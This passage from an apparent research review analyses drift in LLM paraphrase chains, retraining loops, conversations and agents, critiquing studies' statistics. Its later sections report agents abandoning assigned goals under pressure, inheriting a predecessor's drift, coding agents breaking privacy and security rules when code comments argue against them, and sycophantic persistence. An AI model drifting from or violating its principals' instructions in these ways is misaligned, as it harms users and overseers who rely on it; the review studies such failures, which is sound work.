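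When evidence about the true rule was weak, the probability that the model answered "screen: off" rose to nearly 1 for five of the six preference strengths tested. Stronger evidence limited the preference's effect. The models became almost certain of a single rule, as the theory predicts for interpreters that choose the most probable reading.

In one version of the experiment, the chain began with eight examples that fitted two rules equally well, and only one of the rules had the screen off. When GPT-3.5 learned only from its predecessor's examples, its final rule explained an average of 4.8 of the original eight. When a program checked each proposed rule against the originals, the average rose to 7.7. But in all four models tested, the share of chains that ended with "screen: off" stayed the same or rose with the check. The check removed errors that contradicted the original message, but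 the models' preference still determined whatever the message had not settled. Similarly, if an auditor compares support briefs with a request that never mentions refunds, the comparison will not remove the agents' default on refunds, however often it is repeated.

In another task, the models invented acronyms, using the previous generation's acronyms as examples. When the first set contained between four and ten acronyms that were common words, common words made up between 92% and 98% of the final set. When the first set contained only two, they made up 44%. Chains from most starting points therefore ended with similar shares of common words, but those that started with two had not reached that level.

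### Repeated paraphrasing

Wording can settle into a repeating pattern even when the meaning has no single default. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences 15 times in succession. The chains soon alternated between two versions. For example, a sentence about the filibuster switched between "In this way, the filibuster serves as a safeguard" and "In this manner, the filibuster acts as a protection".

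Wang and colleagues measured the pattern by comparing each text with the one two steps earlier, on a scale where 1 means identical. Average similarity ranged from 0.60 for Llama 3 70B to 0.86 for one version of Qwen2.5, with GPT-4o mini at 0.83. Even when the prompt required varied grammar, texts two steps apart differed by 33% on average, while a single paraphrase differed from its source by 68%. The cycle persisted when the team switched between prompts or between models, and it also appeared in repeated translation and polishing.

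Alternation between two texts is hard to reconcile with Bayesian sampling. In a settled chain of readers who share a prior and sample from their posteriors, texts two steps apart differ on average at least as much as neighboring ones. The instruction to paraphrase probably explains the alternation. A paraphrase has to differ from the text the model is given, and the easiest acceptable one to write is often the text from two steps back, which the model can't see. When Wang and colleagues also showed the model that earlier text and asked it to avoid both, it began cycling through three texts.

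Drift levels off in these cycles, but without the loss of information that a pull toward a single default causes. Each starting text has its own cycle, so it keeps most of what distinguishes it from the others. For example, the sentence about the filibuster is still about the filibuster after 15 rounds.

How outputs are selected also matters. Wang and colleagues had each model write ten candidates and passed on the most probable. When they chose a candidate at random instead, the cycles weakened. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (Geng, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) compared always choosing the most probable next word with random sampling, over longer chains. With the most probable word, the chains reached a fixed sentence or a short cycle within a few steps. With random sampling, GPT-4o mini often still produced new wordings after hundreds of steps. Between 66% and 76%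 of the 500-step chains, depending on the source of the sentences, produced at least one new sentence in the last 50 steps. Some sentences still recurred, and about ten of them typically formed the core of a chain.

A chain can keep rewording a text without its meaning drifting further. But Geng and colleagues conclude that these chains had not reached a stable distribution after 500 steps, so leveling off can take far more steps than any realistic hierarchy would run.

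Most of this research uses older models, but Geng and colleagues included DeepSeek V4 Flash, a 2026 model, in chains where it alternated with GPT-4o mini. Sentences recurred in those chains too. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) describes research in which programs also converged as a model repeatedly refactored them. It cites translation chains whose distortion depended on chain length, which is consistent with either mean reversion or constant bias.

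### Loops through images

A chain that alternates between text and images loses more at each step, because neither a picture nor a description can carry every detail of the other. Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, connected the image generator Stable Diffusion XL to LLaVA, a model that describes images. They ran 700 loops of 100 iterations from varied prompts, at seven levels of randomness. Every loop ended in one of 12 motifs, such as stormy lighthouses and palatial interiors.

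Constant bias is an unlikely explanation because one fixed shift would not bring hundreds of different starting scenes to the same few motifs. The result recurred with four image generators and four describers, according to *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them, AIs veer towards the generic*, a notice from the science news service Scimex. Hintze attributes the motifs largely to the training data, particularly to what people tend to photograph.

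In loops of up to 1,000 iterations, the images became consistent after about 100, but some suddenly switched to another generic motif several hundred iterations later. Griffiths and Kalish's two-reading example behaves the same way. So a chain that looks settled may have reached only one of several defaults.

Similarity between successive outputs is weaker evidence that drift levels off. In a loop of this kind, *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) found that the similarity between successive images was generally above 0.75 from the second iteration on, and interpreted this as a sign of rapid convergence. But a chain with a small constant bias also produces similar successive outputs. Comparing late outputs with much earlier ones would be a better test.

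### When each model learns from the last

In the chains described so far, only the message changed. In a chain of retraining, each generation of a model learns from text that the previous generation wrote, so the model interpreting the message can change too. Researchers call the usual result model collapse, in which rare expressions and ideas disappear from the output. Geng and colleagues stress that passing text between fixed models is a different process, because it applies the same transformation at every step and can increase or reduce the variety of sentences.

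Whether drift levels off depends on whether the default m moves. It stays fixed if the models are fixed, but it can move if training continues from the previous generation's weights. Suppose the default moves away by δ per generation, while each generation closes a share θ of the gap between the output and the default. The output eventually trails the default by about δ/θ and moves by δ per generation, so drift keeps growing at a constant rate even though every step reverts toward a default.

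Drift kept growing when Ren and colleagues repeatedly retrained Llama 2 7B on its own answers. In each round, the model wrote several answers to a prompt, another model ranked them by helpfulness, and training made the first model more likely to produce the best answers and less likely to produce the worst. Measured helpfulness improved, but the answers kept getting longer. Length grew more slowly when the team instructed the ranking model to prefer concise answers. A much stricter brevity requirement made the answers less helpful.

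Retraining may also have no single default to return to. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) analyzes simple models that count short sequences of words, generate new text and count again. With unlimited text, many different distributions reproduce themselves exactly, so nothing pulls the models toward any one of them. If the text is limited, a rare sequence may by chance be missing from one generation, even without a bias or a prior, and a model that only counts cannot bring it back.

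In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) kept the default fixed by starting each of ten generations from the same base model, either Llama 2 7B or Mistral 7B. They trained it on 50,000 passages from the previous generation. They measured systematicity (how consistently sentences with similar meanings have similar grammar) and the share of verb forms that were regular. In some runs, another model scored the passages on how well they conveyed information, and only the best 70% went on to the next generation.

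| Generation | Systematicity, no filter | Systematicity, quality filter | Regular English verb forms, no filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| 7 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Without a filter, systematicity rose for three generations and then fell below where it began, so extrapolating from the first three generations would have given the wrong direction. A single mean-reverting quantity with a pull between 0 and 1 can't rise and then fall like this on average, because it approaches its default from one side.

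Guo and colleagues also ran chains that started from artificial text with perfectly regular grammar. These started at 0.52 and ended at 0.33, close to the 0.31 of the chains that started from ordinary text. The gap between the two kinds of chain shrank from 0.11 to 0.02, which suggests reversion. The researchers interpret this as convergence to the models' prior, but both kinds of chain were still falling well after their peaks, and ten generations are too few to show where they would level off.

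The share of regular verb forms did not level off. It rose by 0.02 to 0.03 per generation throughout, as it would under constant bias. It could keep rising at that rate for only about five more generations before reaching 1.

The quality filter kept systematicity at 0.48. Discarding 30% of the passages at random left it at 0.33, about the same as with no filter, so the benefit came from the quality scores and not from having less text.

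## Drift measured turn by turn in conversations

In the rewriting chains, each step used a fresh copy of a model that saw only the last text. In a conversation, the model reads the whole exchange before every reply, usually including the original instruction. Dongre and colleagues make the most direct claim that drift levels off under these conditions, at a stable level that reminders of the goal can lower. They reject the common view that drift accumulates without limit as a conversation gets longer.

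### How "Drift No More?" measures drift

At each turn, Dongre and colleagues give the same history to a test model and to GPT-4.1, then compare the probabilities that the two models assign to possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). If q(y) is the test model's probability for token y and p(y) is GPT-4.1's, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is

D = Σ q(y) ln(q(y)/p(y))

summed over all tokens. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and has no upper limit. If the test model gives "promptly" a probability of 0.9 and "carefully" 0.1, while GPT-4.1 has them the other way round, the divergence is 1.76. GPT-4.1 also receives the original goal, and it stands in for a model that keeps to that goal.

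The team used two settings. In the first, a model rewrote a passage for eight turns under fixed rules, such as exactly three bullet points, a formal academic tone and 100 to 200 words. From the second turn on, new instructions increasingly conflicted with the rules, for example by asking for a conversational style or a personal anecdote. The second setting was τ-bench, a benchmark in which one model plays a customer with a fixed goal, such as exchanging a keyboard or booking a flight, and another model serves the customer. The tested models played the customers. In some runs, the team restated the rules at turns 3 and 6 of the rewriting task, or the goal at turns 4 and 7 of the customer conversations.

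They describe the results with the recurrence

Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ + g(Dₜ) + ηₜ − δₜ

where g is the systematic change at the current divergence, η is noise that never exceeds ε in size, and δ is the effect of a reminder. Since δ subtracts an amount that does not depend on the current divergence, it works like a constant bias in the helpful direction, unlike the correction γ, which removes a share of the deviation. From this recurrence they derive a limit on the distance from the equilibrium D*:

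|Dₜ − D*| ≤ λᵗ|D₀ − D*| + (ε − δ̄)/(1 − λ)

Here δ̄ is the average strength of the reminders and λ is assumed to be between 0 and 1, so each turn shrinks the distance to D*. The formula therefore assumes leveling off without giving a reason to expect it. It also fails when the reminders are stronger than the noise, which is when Dongre and colleagues expect them to lower the equilibrium. In that case the right-hand side eventually becomes negative, but a distance cannot be negative. They present the bound as illustrative, so the evidence for leveling off has to come from the data.

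### What the fitted slopes imply

Dongre and colleagues published six fits of the regression described earlier and took a negative slope as evidence of a restoring force. The fitted levels match those of the rewriting task. Retention is one plus the slope, and R² is the share of the variation in the changes that the fitted line explains.

| Model | Condition | Slope | Retention | Fitted level | R² |
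|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No reminders | −0.957 | 0.04 | 1.8 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4.1 | Reminders | −1.250 | −0.25 | 0.6 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No reminders | −1.049 | −0.05 | 14.8 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Reminders | −1.007 | −0.01 | 15.7 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No reminders | −1.432 | −0.43 | 20.4 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reminders | −2.444 | −1.44 | 17.6 | 0.54 |

All six slopes are negative, but independent noise around a fixed level also gives a negative slope, of −1, as in the earlier example of agents that all read the original message. Such noise gives an R² of 0.5, because the current error and the next one each contribute half the variance of the change. Without reminders, GPT-4.1 and the 70B model match both values almost exactly. Their divergence apparently fluctuated around a level it had reached by the first turn, and one turn's value barely helped predict the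 next.

Chance explains the 8B model's retention of −0.43 more simply than a real tendency for turns with unusually high divergence to lead to turns with unusually low divergence. Each fit seems to use only seven points, one for each change between the eight turns. All six published rank correlations are multiples of 1/28, as they must be with seven points. With so few points, pure noise often produces a slope 0.4 away from −1.

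With so few points, the data also can't rule out a random walk. For GPT-4.1 and the 70B model, the slope without reminders is about 2.2 standard errors from zero, but a unit-root test would need at least 2.86 to reject a random walk, even in a large sample.

The fit for GPT-4.1 is the most revealing because it compares the reference model with itself. Two copies that read the same history should give the same probabilities, so any divergence between them is noise. Yet the regression gives about as strong a restoring force for GPT-4.1 as for the 70B model. Because it gives this result even when there is nothing to restore, it can't show that the Llama models were returning to an equilibrium. Dongre and colleagues also say elsewhere that GPT-4.1's divergence from itself stays below 0.05, which is hard to reconcile with the fitted level of 1.8.

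With reminders, the fit for the 8B model is unstable by the recurrence's own criterion. A retention of −1.44 means that each deviation changes sign and grows by 44%, so a deviation of 1 would become one of about 13 after seven turns. The conversations probably didn't behave like that. Reminders arrived at only two turns, but a single line was fitted to all of them. The fit is therefore weak evidence about an equilibrium, yet Dongre and colleagues' main example of reminders lowering the equilibrium is the fall from 20.4 to 17.6 in this model. In the 70B model, the fitted level rose from 14.8 to 15.7. That rise is small relative to the standard error of roughly 2.5, but it doesn't support their description of the shift as consistently downward.

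### Reminders in the customer conversations

τ-bench provides better evidence that reminders help. Another model, o1, with access to the customer's original profile and goal, scored each reply from 1 (not aligned) to 5 (perfectly aligned).

| Model playing the customer | Divergence, no reminders | Divergence, reminders | Judge's score, no reminders | Judge's score, reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
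| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.83 | 5.39 | 2.84 | 3.30 |
| Qwen2 7B | 6.82 | 6.38 | 2.86 | 3.38 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.88 | 6.07 | 2.69 | 3.42 |

These are averages over all turns, including the three before the first reminder, so they probably understate the effect on later turns. In some conversations, the divergence started to rise again after a reminder. This would happen if a pull away from the goal continued between reminders. A developer who wants divergence to stay lower throughout would therefore have to repeat the reminder regularly.

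### Distance from another model

Divergence from GPT-4.1 is different from deviation from the objective. If a test model and GPT-4.1 both drop the academic tone at turn 5, the divergence between them may not change. If the test model follows every rule but in wording GPT-4.1 would not have used, the divergence is high from the start. In τ-bench, reminders raised the judge's scores for all three models but slightly lowered a separate semantic similarity score for two of them. Dongre and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4.1 is an imperfect reference and that a different one could give different estimates.

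If the retention is near zero, the fitted levels of 15 to 20 for the Llama models mostly reflect how differently these models and GPT-4.1 write, since that difference was present at the start of the conversation. A more direct measure of drift would compare each model given the full history with the same model given only the original goal. The divergence between the two would start at zero, so any growth would come from the conversation.

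Even so, Dongre and colleagues saw no steady growth. In τ-bench, divergence stayed within a fairly narrow band from early to late turns and sometimes fell slightly, while the judge's scores were stable or improved a little. The scores are the better evidence because they refer to the goal, but they were mediocre throughout, so the models playing customers may already have been some way from their goals in the first few turns.

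A slow constant bias could still have gone unnoticed. In the rewriting task, the 70B model's divergence varied by about 4.3 from turn to turn. With that much noise, steady growth of 1.3 per turn over eight turns would be only two standard errors from zero, even though it would add 9 to a level of about 15.

Even if the drift did level off, it would be hard to say why, because the models in both settings could correct toward the objective by rereading their rules or goal at every turn. The rewriting prompt also told them to check every rule before answering. An agent halfway down the support hierarchy that sees only the brief from above can't correct itself this way, so stability in these conversations is weak evidence of stability in a chain of handoffs.

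### Drift that enforcement holds back

*Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) presents the other prominent model in which drift levels off. It uses the equation introduced earlier, dD = (α − γD)dt + σdW, where a constant bias α increases drift and a correction of strength γ pulls the agent back toward compliance, so drift settles around α/γ. Bhardwaj attributes the bias to causes such as instructions losing influence as the context fills up. The correction comes from software that checks each response and prompts the agent to fix violations.

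Because all the leveling off in this model comes from enforcement, Bhardwaj expected drift to keep growing in sessions without a contract.

The model also limits how often drift strays far above its average. Once the process has settled, the probability that it exceeds α/γ by more than η is at most exp(−γη²/σ²). A developer can use this to decide how strong enforcement has to be. To keep drift below D_max with probability at least 1 − ε, it is enough that α/γ is below D_max and

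γ(D_max − α/γ)² ≥ σ² ln(1/ε)

If α = 0.02, σ = 0.05 and drift may exceed 0.3 at most 5% of the time, γ must be at least about 0.19. This calculation is useful only if α, γ and σ stay constant during a session and the developer can estimate them.

Bhardwaj fit the equation to real sessions in which GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 3 gave financial advice over 12 turns. Each model had 30 sessions under a contract and 30 without one. The fits to the contracted sessions had an R² between 0.49 and 0.75, which Bhardwaj takes as confirmation of mean reversion.

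The shape of the curves suggests otherwise. Under the equation, drift that starts below its long-run level rises fastest at the beginning and then flattens. In all four models, drift was instead stable at first and rose in the second half. GPT-5.2's drift stayed near 0.083 for eight turns and then doubled to 0.169 by turn 12. An R² of this size doesn't establish that drift levels off, because a nearly straight line can also explain much of the variation in a rising series, and the equation produces a nearly straight line when γ is small.

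Comparing these sessions with an earlier experiment, in which the same models had six-turn sessions, points the same way.

| Model | Average drift, 6 turns | Average drift, 12 turns | Soft violations, 6 turns | Soft violations, 12 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.084 | 0.109 | 6.1 | 15.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.117 | 0.180 | 6.5 | 18.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.073 | 0.069 | 5.2 | 9.8 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.154 | 0.198 | 6.8 | 19.3 |

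Soft violations are breaches of rules on things like tone, which the contract allows if the agent corrects them soon enough. For three of the four models, doubling the session length multiplied these violations by 2.6 to 2.9, so the rate per turn rose, although Bhardwaj describes their number as roughly proportional to session length. Only Llama's results look like those of a process that had already settled. The highest drift in any model was 0.264, below the alert threshold Bhardwaj had set in advance. Drift was therefore still moderate after 12 turns, but this is little evidence of how large it would be by turn 50.

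The experiments don't show that enforcement limited drift either. Sessions without a contract have no drift score, because the score measures distance from the contract, so Bhardwaj could not test the prediction that drift would keep growing in them. When the same software checked these sessions afterwards, it found less than one soft violation per session, far fewer than under a contract. Bhardwaj argues that contracts reveal violations that would otherwise go unnoticed, but this is a strange explanation if the software applied the same rules to both kinds of session.

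Another experiment removed the recovery mechanism, which should lower γ and raise the drift. In each of the four models, average drift was the same to three decimal places with and without recovery (0.084 for GPT-5.2, for example). Bhardwaj concludes that the drift score does not depend on enforcement. If so, the score can't be the quantity in the equation, because enforcement determines that quantity's long-run level. Such exact agreement would also be surprising if each condition had its own sessions, so the figures may not be separate measurements.

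In the same framework, Bhardwaj shows that total drift across several agents in a row is at most the sum of what each agent and each handoff adds, so the upper bound grows with the length of the chain. If every agent adds 0.02 and every handoff 0.01, the bound is 0.14 for five agents and 0.29 for ten. This is a worst case in which no deviation offsets another, so drift in a real chain may not grow this way. Still, even if drift levels off within each agent's session, that alone would not make it level off along the chain.

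### Behavior that repeats itself

Evidence from conversations suggests that all the models so far are wrong, though perhaps not by much, to assume that only the current state matters. Under that assumption, if two support agents allow 110 minutes a ticket, the recursion predicts the same next step for both, even if one drifted there gradually and the other started there.

Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, studied whether a model that has shown a behavior once is more likely to show it again. The behaviors were refusing a request, giving false information (hallucination), and adopting the user's opinion (sycophancy). They ran 100 conversations for each combination of three open models and six datasets, putting similar questions next to each other. They recorded whether each answer showed the behavior, then calculated how often the behavior followed an answer that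 showed it and how often it followed one that didn't.

With two states, the retention is the difference between these two probabilities. On one set of harmful requests, the models refused 90% of the time after a refusal and 33% of the time after an answer, which gives a retention of 0.57. Retention averaged 0.31 over all six datasets. Refusals were the most persistent behavior, and hallucinations were the least, at about 0.12. In GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which the team tested only on hallucination and sycophancy, retention ranged from about zero to 0.40.

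The team also found that persistence was stronger when the models' internal activations with and without a behavior were more clearly separated. When a model switched from one state to the other, its activations covered on average about 77% of the angle between the two states. The summary published with *Old Habits Die Hard* calls this a "geometric trap" that makes it hard for a model to change direction.

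"Trap" is too strong a word for these probabilities. If only the last answer mattered, a retention of 0.57 would mean that a refusal raises the chance of another refusal by 57 percentage points one turn later, 32 points two turns later, and 3 points six turns later. The effect would halve every 1.2 turns, which is mean reversion. It works like Griffiths and Kalish's example of a brief with two readings.

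The most recent turn had the largest influence, but a model was more likely to repeat a behavior if it had also shown it two or three turns back. So the half-life calculated from a single step is too short, and a model that has kept up a behavior for several turns is harder to shift than one that has just started.

Part of the persistence probably comes from the similarity of neighboring questions, since a model that refuses one harmful request is likely to refuse a similar one whether or not it remembers the first. To separate this from the influence of the previous answer, Simhi and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B's answers to the same question after different previous answers. They report that the model still tended to repeat its previous behavior, but the effect seems fairly small. Having shown the behavior in the previous answer raised its probability by about 3 points for hallucination,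 5 to 17 for refusal and 13 to 20 for sycophancy. When the team shuffled the questions so that neighboring ones were unrelated, most of the persistence disappeared, as either explanation would predict.

### Stances that shift as context accumulates

Earlier conversation or reading can also move a model away from its default. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their positions before and after a long stretch of either. After ten rounds of debate with another model, GPT-5 had changed its stated position on 54.7% of questions about moral dilemmas and safety. When the other model tried to persuade it with relevant information, the share was 72.7%.

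Models changed their stated positions after reading, even when nobody was trying to persuade them. Grok 4 gave a different answer to 27.2% of political questions after reading long texts by political authors, while GPT-OSS-120B did so for 6.7%. The positions shifted toward the politics of the text. A few relevant passages don't seem to be the cause, since hiding the 200 sentences most closely related to each question made no consistent difference. In AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), Jiayi Geng adds that more capable models often shifted more, perhaps because they absorb more of what they read.

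In the persuasion experiments with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, most changes in stated positions came in the early rounds, but changes in behavior, such as which tool a model chose for a task, kept growing more common as the conversation went on. A developer who asked an agent about its objective every few turns could conclude that drift had stopped while the agent's actions were still changing.

The pattern of drift also depended on the text. With two conservative books, shifts kept increasing as the models read 5,000, 20,000 and then 80,000 tokens. With two progressive books, most shifts came early, and models that hadn't changed their position by then generally didn't do so later. Those shifts may have stopped sooner because the models' initial answers were mostly progressive, which left less room to move in that direction. If so, this is another case in which drift seems to reach an equilibrium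 because the answers are near the end of the scale.

Bayes' rule suggests why accumulated context behaves differently from a chain of messages. Each agent in a chain reads one message, so its prior has the same weight every time. In a conversation, evidence accumulates and the prior counts for less with each turn. Suppose an agent's prior for how long tickets should take is centered on its default, with a standard deviation of 10 minutes, and each turn adds an independent hint pointing to a different time, with a standard deviation of 20 minutes. After L turns, the agent has moved L/(L + 4) of the way from its default to the hinted time.

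This drift also levels off, but at the point the context suggests, which may be far from both the default and the objective. The agent covers half the distance in four turns and 90% in 36, while a chain with a constant pull and the same half-life would cover 90% in about 13. A constant pull fitted to the first few turns would therefore predict that the drift ends much sooner than it does.

Geng and colleagues measured the shifts immediately after the conversation or reading, and they note that nobody knows how long such shifts last or whether later conversation reverses them. In a hierarchy, an agent that receives only a brief starts without the sender's accumulated context. But if that context has already changed what the sender wrote in the brief, the next agent can't tell the change from the original request.

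## Agents pursuing goals and passing tasks to one another

In a conversation, drift changes what a model writes. An agent also buys things, edits files and instructs other agents, so the effects of a deviation can last after the agent has stopped deviating. Experiments with such agents are the closest to the support hierarchy, though most follow one agent at a time.

### A fund manager under pressure

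In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had four models manage a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of an agent's context, gave the agent one goal, either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it held. For 30 simulated quarters, the agent received emails and news articles containing arguments for the other goal, but no orders to switch. The drift score, which runs from 0 to 1, compares the share of the budget that went into stocks fitting the assigned goal with the share in a run without this pressure.

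The final scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the assigned goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. A stronger prompt, which told the agent to pursue only its assigned goal and ignore the other, nearly eliminated the drift.

These scores can't show whether drift levels off, because each one covers all the quarters so far. If an agent with the same budget each quarter follows its goal for five quarters and then abandons it completely, its cumulative drift is 50% after ten quarters, 75% after twenty and 83% after thirty. That curve flattens much as it would under mean reversion, even though the agent's behavior changed only once. The experiment also rewarded drift, since agents that bought the wrong stocks began to receive articles praising the fund's strategy.

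In a harder version, the agent first pursued profit for up to 64 quarters, as a temporary step toward cutting emissions, and then had to return to the emissions goal by itself. All four models drifted more after pursuing profit for longer. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs. Agents failed to sell the old stocks more often than they bought new wrong ones.

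Arike and colleagues tested three explanations for the drift, including that the agents were losing track of a distant instruction. To test that one, they replaced the temporary phase with one message of equal length that repeated a single token, and most drift scores were much lower. When they instead kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's own turns with nonsense, drift rose with the number of nonsense turns. This suggests that agents copy their own earlier behavior, though most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant. If agents do this, their default changes with their behavior, and there may be no fixed m for them to return to.

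The third explanation was that some agents are better at reminding themselves of the original goal while they pursue the temporary one. To test it, the team had GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each continue from the other's history of the temporary phase. GPT-4o mini drifted less after Sonnet's history than after its own, and Sonnet made some wrong investment decisions after GPT-4o mini's history, which it had never done after its own. Most of these differences were not statistically significant either, and a large gap between the two models remained.

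### Drift inherited from another agent

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the profit experiment with newer models, scoring the current portfolio instead of the cumulative record so that an agent could recover. GPT-4o mini drifted again, but the newer models' drift stayed at zero for all 30 quarters, apart from minor fluctuations.

The team then had each newer model take over the same run, in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and continue it for ten quarters. The system prompt still contained the profit goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally took actions that increased the drift. Models that reason before answering resisted the drift better, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash often seemed to identify the right goal yet struggled to pursue it, even with reasoning switched on. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently adhered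 to the profit goal.

This is close to the earlier test with two starting points, since each model began once at the objective and once far from it.

| | Starting at the objective | Starting from a drifted history |
|---|---|---|
| Constant push | Moves away | Moves further away |
| Strong pull to a fixed default | Approaches the default | Approaches the same default |
| Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Stays | Usually moves further away |
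| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini | Stays | Returns |

Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed on course during their own 30 quarters, although a constant bias would have made them drift. The gap between their two runs widened, whereas a strong pull toward one default would have narrowed it. The combined recursion can produce a widening gap only if θ + γ is negative. A more natural explanation is that these models have two stable states, and the history determines which one they are in.

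In another test, Menon and colleagues let each model pursue profit for 15 quarters, then changed the goal in the system prompt to low emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, so they were following the instruction. This makes it unlikely that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini were pulled back to profit as a default, because it is a fund manager's usual aim. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept to the old goal. Nearly every run followed one goal or the other completely, as one would expect with two stable states.

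The inherited drift comes partly from the holdings the agents took over. In the version with a temporary goal, several models put each new budget into the right stocks but didn't sell the wrong ones. If 30 equal quarterly budgets are in the wrong stocks, ten quarters of correct purchases without sales still leave 75% of the portfolio wrong. In the takeover under pressure, all the models continued the same drifted run, and results varied a lot between repetitions. In a simulated emergency room, where the agent sorts a queue of patients, only Qwen3-235B kept notable drift after a similar takeover.

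A model's general tendency to follow its system prompt did not predict its resistance to inheriting drift. When a user message directly contradicted the system prompt, Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than any model except the two GPT models, yet it was among the models most likely to inherit drift.

### Whether drift points toward trained values

If agents revert to a prior, they should drift more when an instruction opposes the preferences they acquired in training than when it agrees with them. All four of the older models drifted more from profit toward low emissions than from low emissions toward profit, which is consistent with reversion to a trained preference for low emissions. But they did drift in both directions, and Arike and colleagues could not rule out that the messages on one side were more persuasive.

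Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*. A coding agent handled 12 requests in random order under a rule that favored one value over another. For example, one rule required it to pass on raw user records, and the opposite rule required it to anonymize them. In some runs, comments in the code argued against the rule. The team tested three pairs of values in both directions, with and without comments, and ran each of three models ten times per condition.

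| The rule favors | The comments favor | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Security | GPT-5 mini reached 100% by the ninth request, and the other two models stayed low |
| Convenience | Security | Rose over time for GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Utility | Privacy | Nearly complete for GPT-5 mini, substantial for Haiku 4.5 |
| Security | Convenience | Low |
| Privacy | Utility | Almost none for GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5, but clear drift in Grok Code Fast 1 |

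GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 drifted in the direction that reversion to a prior predicts. Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from privacy, so if the models are reverting to a default, that default differs between them. The requests came in random order, so harder requests at the end can't explain the rise over time.

The asymmetry is weaker evidence for a pull than it seems, because drift mostly depended on the comments. GPT-5 mini went from never violating the utility rule to violating it almost completely when they were added. A pull like the one in the recursion would act at every step, with or without an argument. Violations of the convenience rule did rise without comments in GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1, but a second model reviewing the runs found no deliberate violations, so the agents may have simply failed to follow the rule. The trained preference seems to determine which arguments succeed.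 In the Bayesian model, the comments would be outside evidence added to the prior, and evidence accumulating over 12 requests would produce the same rising curve.

The comments may also differ in how strong a reason they give for breaking a rule. A notice that auditors have found a serious privacy breach is a better reason than a complaint about lost accuracy, however a model was trained. Since the violation rate cannot exceed 100%, we also can't tell from GPT-5 mini's result whether its drift would have leveled off.

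Menon and colleagues' emergency-room experiment suggests the opposite. They told agents to put insured patients first, while messages and patient deaths pressured the agents to prioritize by medical need. Critical patients had a 20% chance of dying at each step. Most of the newer models still followed the insurance rule over 45 steps, though their trained values would presumably favor medical need. If trained values do pull agents away from an objective, a clear instruction that stays in their context can counteract that pull.

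Some drift is toward the task at hand instead. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes goal drift as a temporary subgoal displacing the overall goal. In one example, an agent keeps searching for information about a film after finding the actress it needed. In another, an agent that checks answers keeps rejecting good ones. What an agent drifts toward then depends on its role, so two copies of one model can drift in different directions.

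Shen and colleagues also tested a form of correction by training a supervising agent that sees the overall goal and intervenes during the work. With about one intervention per task, it raised performance on search tasks by 6.66 points, compared with 1.84 for an untrained supervisor. In a five-role team, the trained supervisor improved results by 5.34 points, while the untrained one made them worse. Restating the goal therefore doesn't guarantee a positive γ, because a supervisor that misjudges the work can add errors.

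### Wrong objects and missing goals

An agent can keep its goal but apply it to the wrong thing. For example, a support agent might find the right customer's order, then three steps later refund a different customer with a similar name. *Binding Drift in Multi-Step Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) calls this binding drift and distinguishes it from error propagation, in which the agent picks the wrong customer at the first step and carries the mistake forward. The study scores the two on separate sets of tasks. Earlier work found that agents choose the right tool but the wrong entity in 24% to 26% of single actions.

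Neither failure is much like a gradual change in an instruction. A mistake carried forward has a constant deviation from the first step on, with β, θ and γ all at zero. With a swap, the deviation is zero until the swap happens. If each step has the same small chance of a swap and nobody notices swaps, the share of agents working on the wrong customer follows the lost-intent formula. That share rises smoothly toward 100%, though no single agent's deviation rises smoothly. *Binding Drift in Multi-Step Tool-Augmented Agents* links swaps to the original choice lying far back in the context, surrounded by distractors, which would make swaps more likely as a task goes on.

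*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026) distinguishes binding drift from commitment drift, in which the goal is missing from later contexts altogether. The agent played puzzle games with its plan in an external store, and ordinary code kept it to that plan. Removing the store raised the share of scored steps on which the agent abandoned its plan from 0% to 100%, while binding errors stayed at zero.

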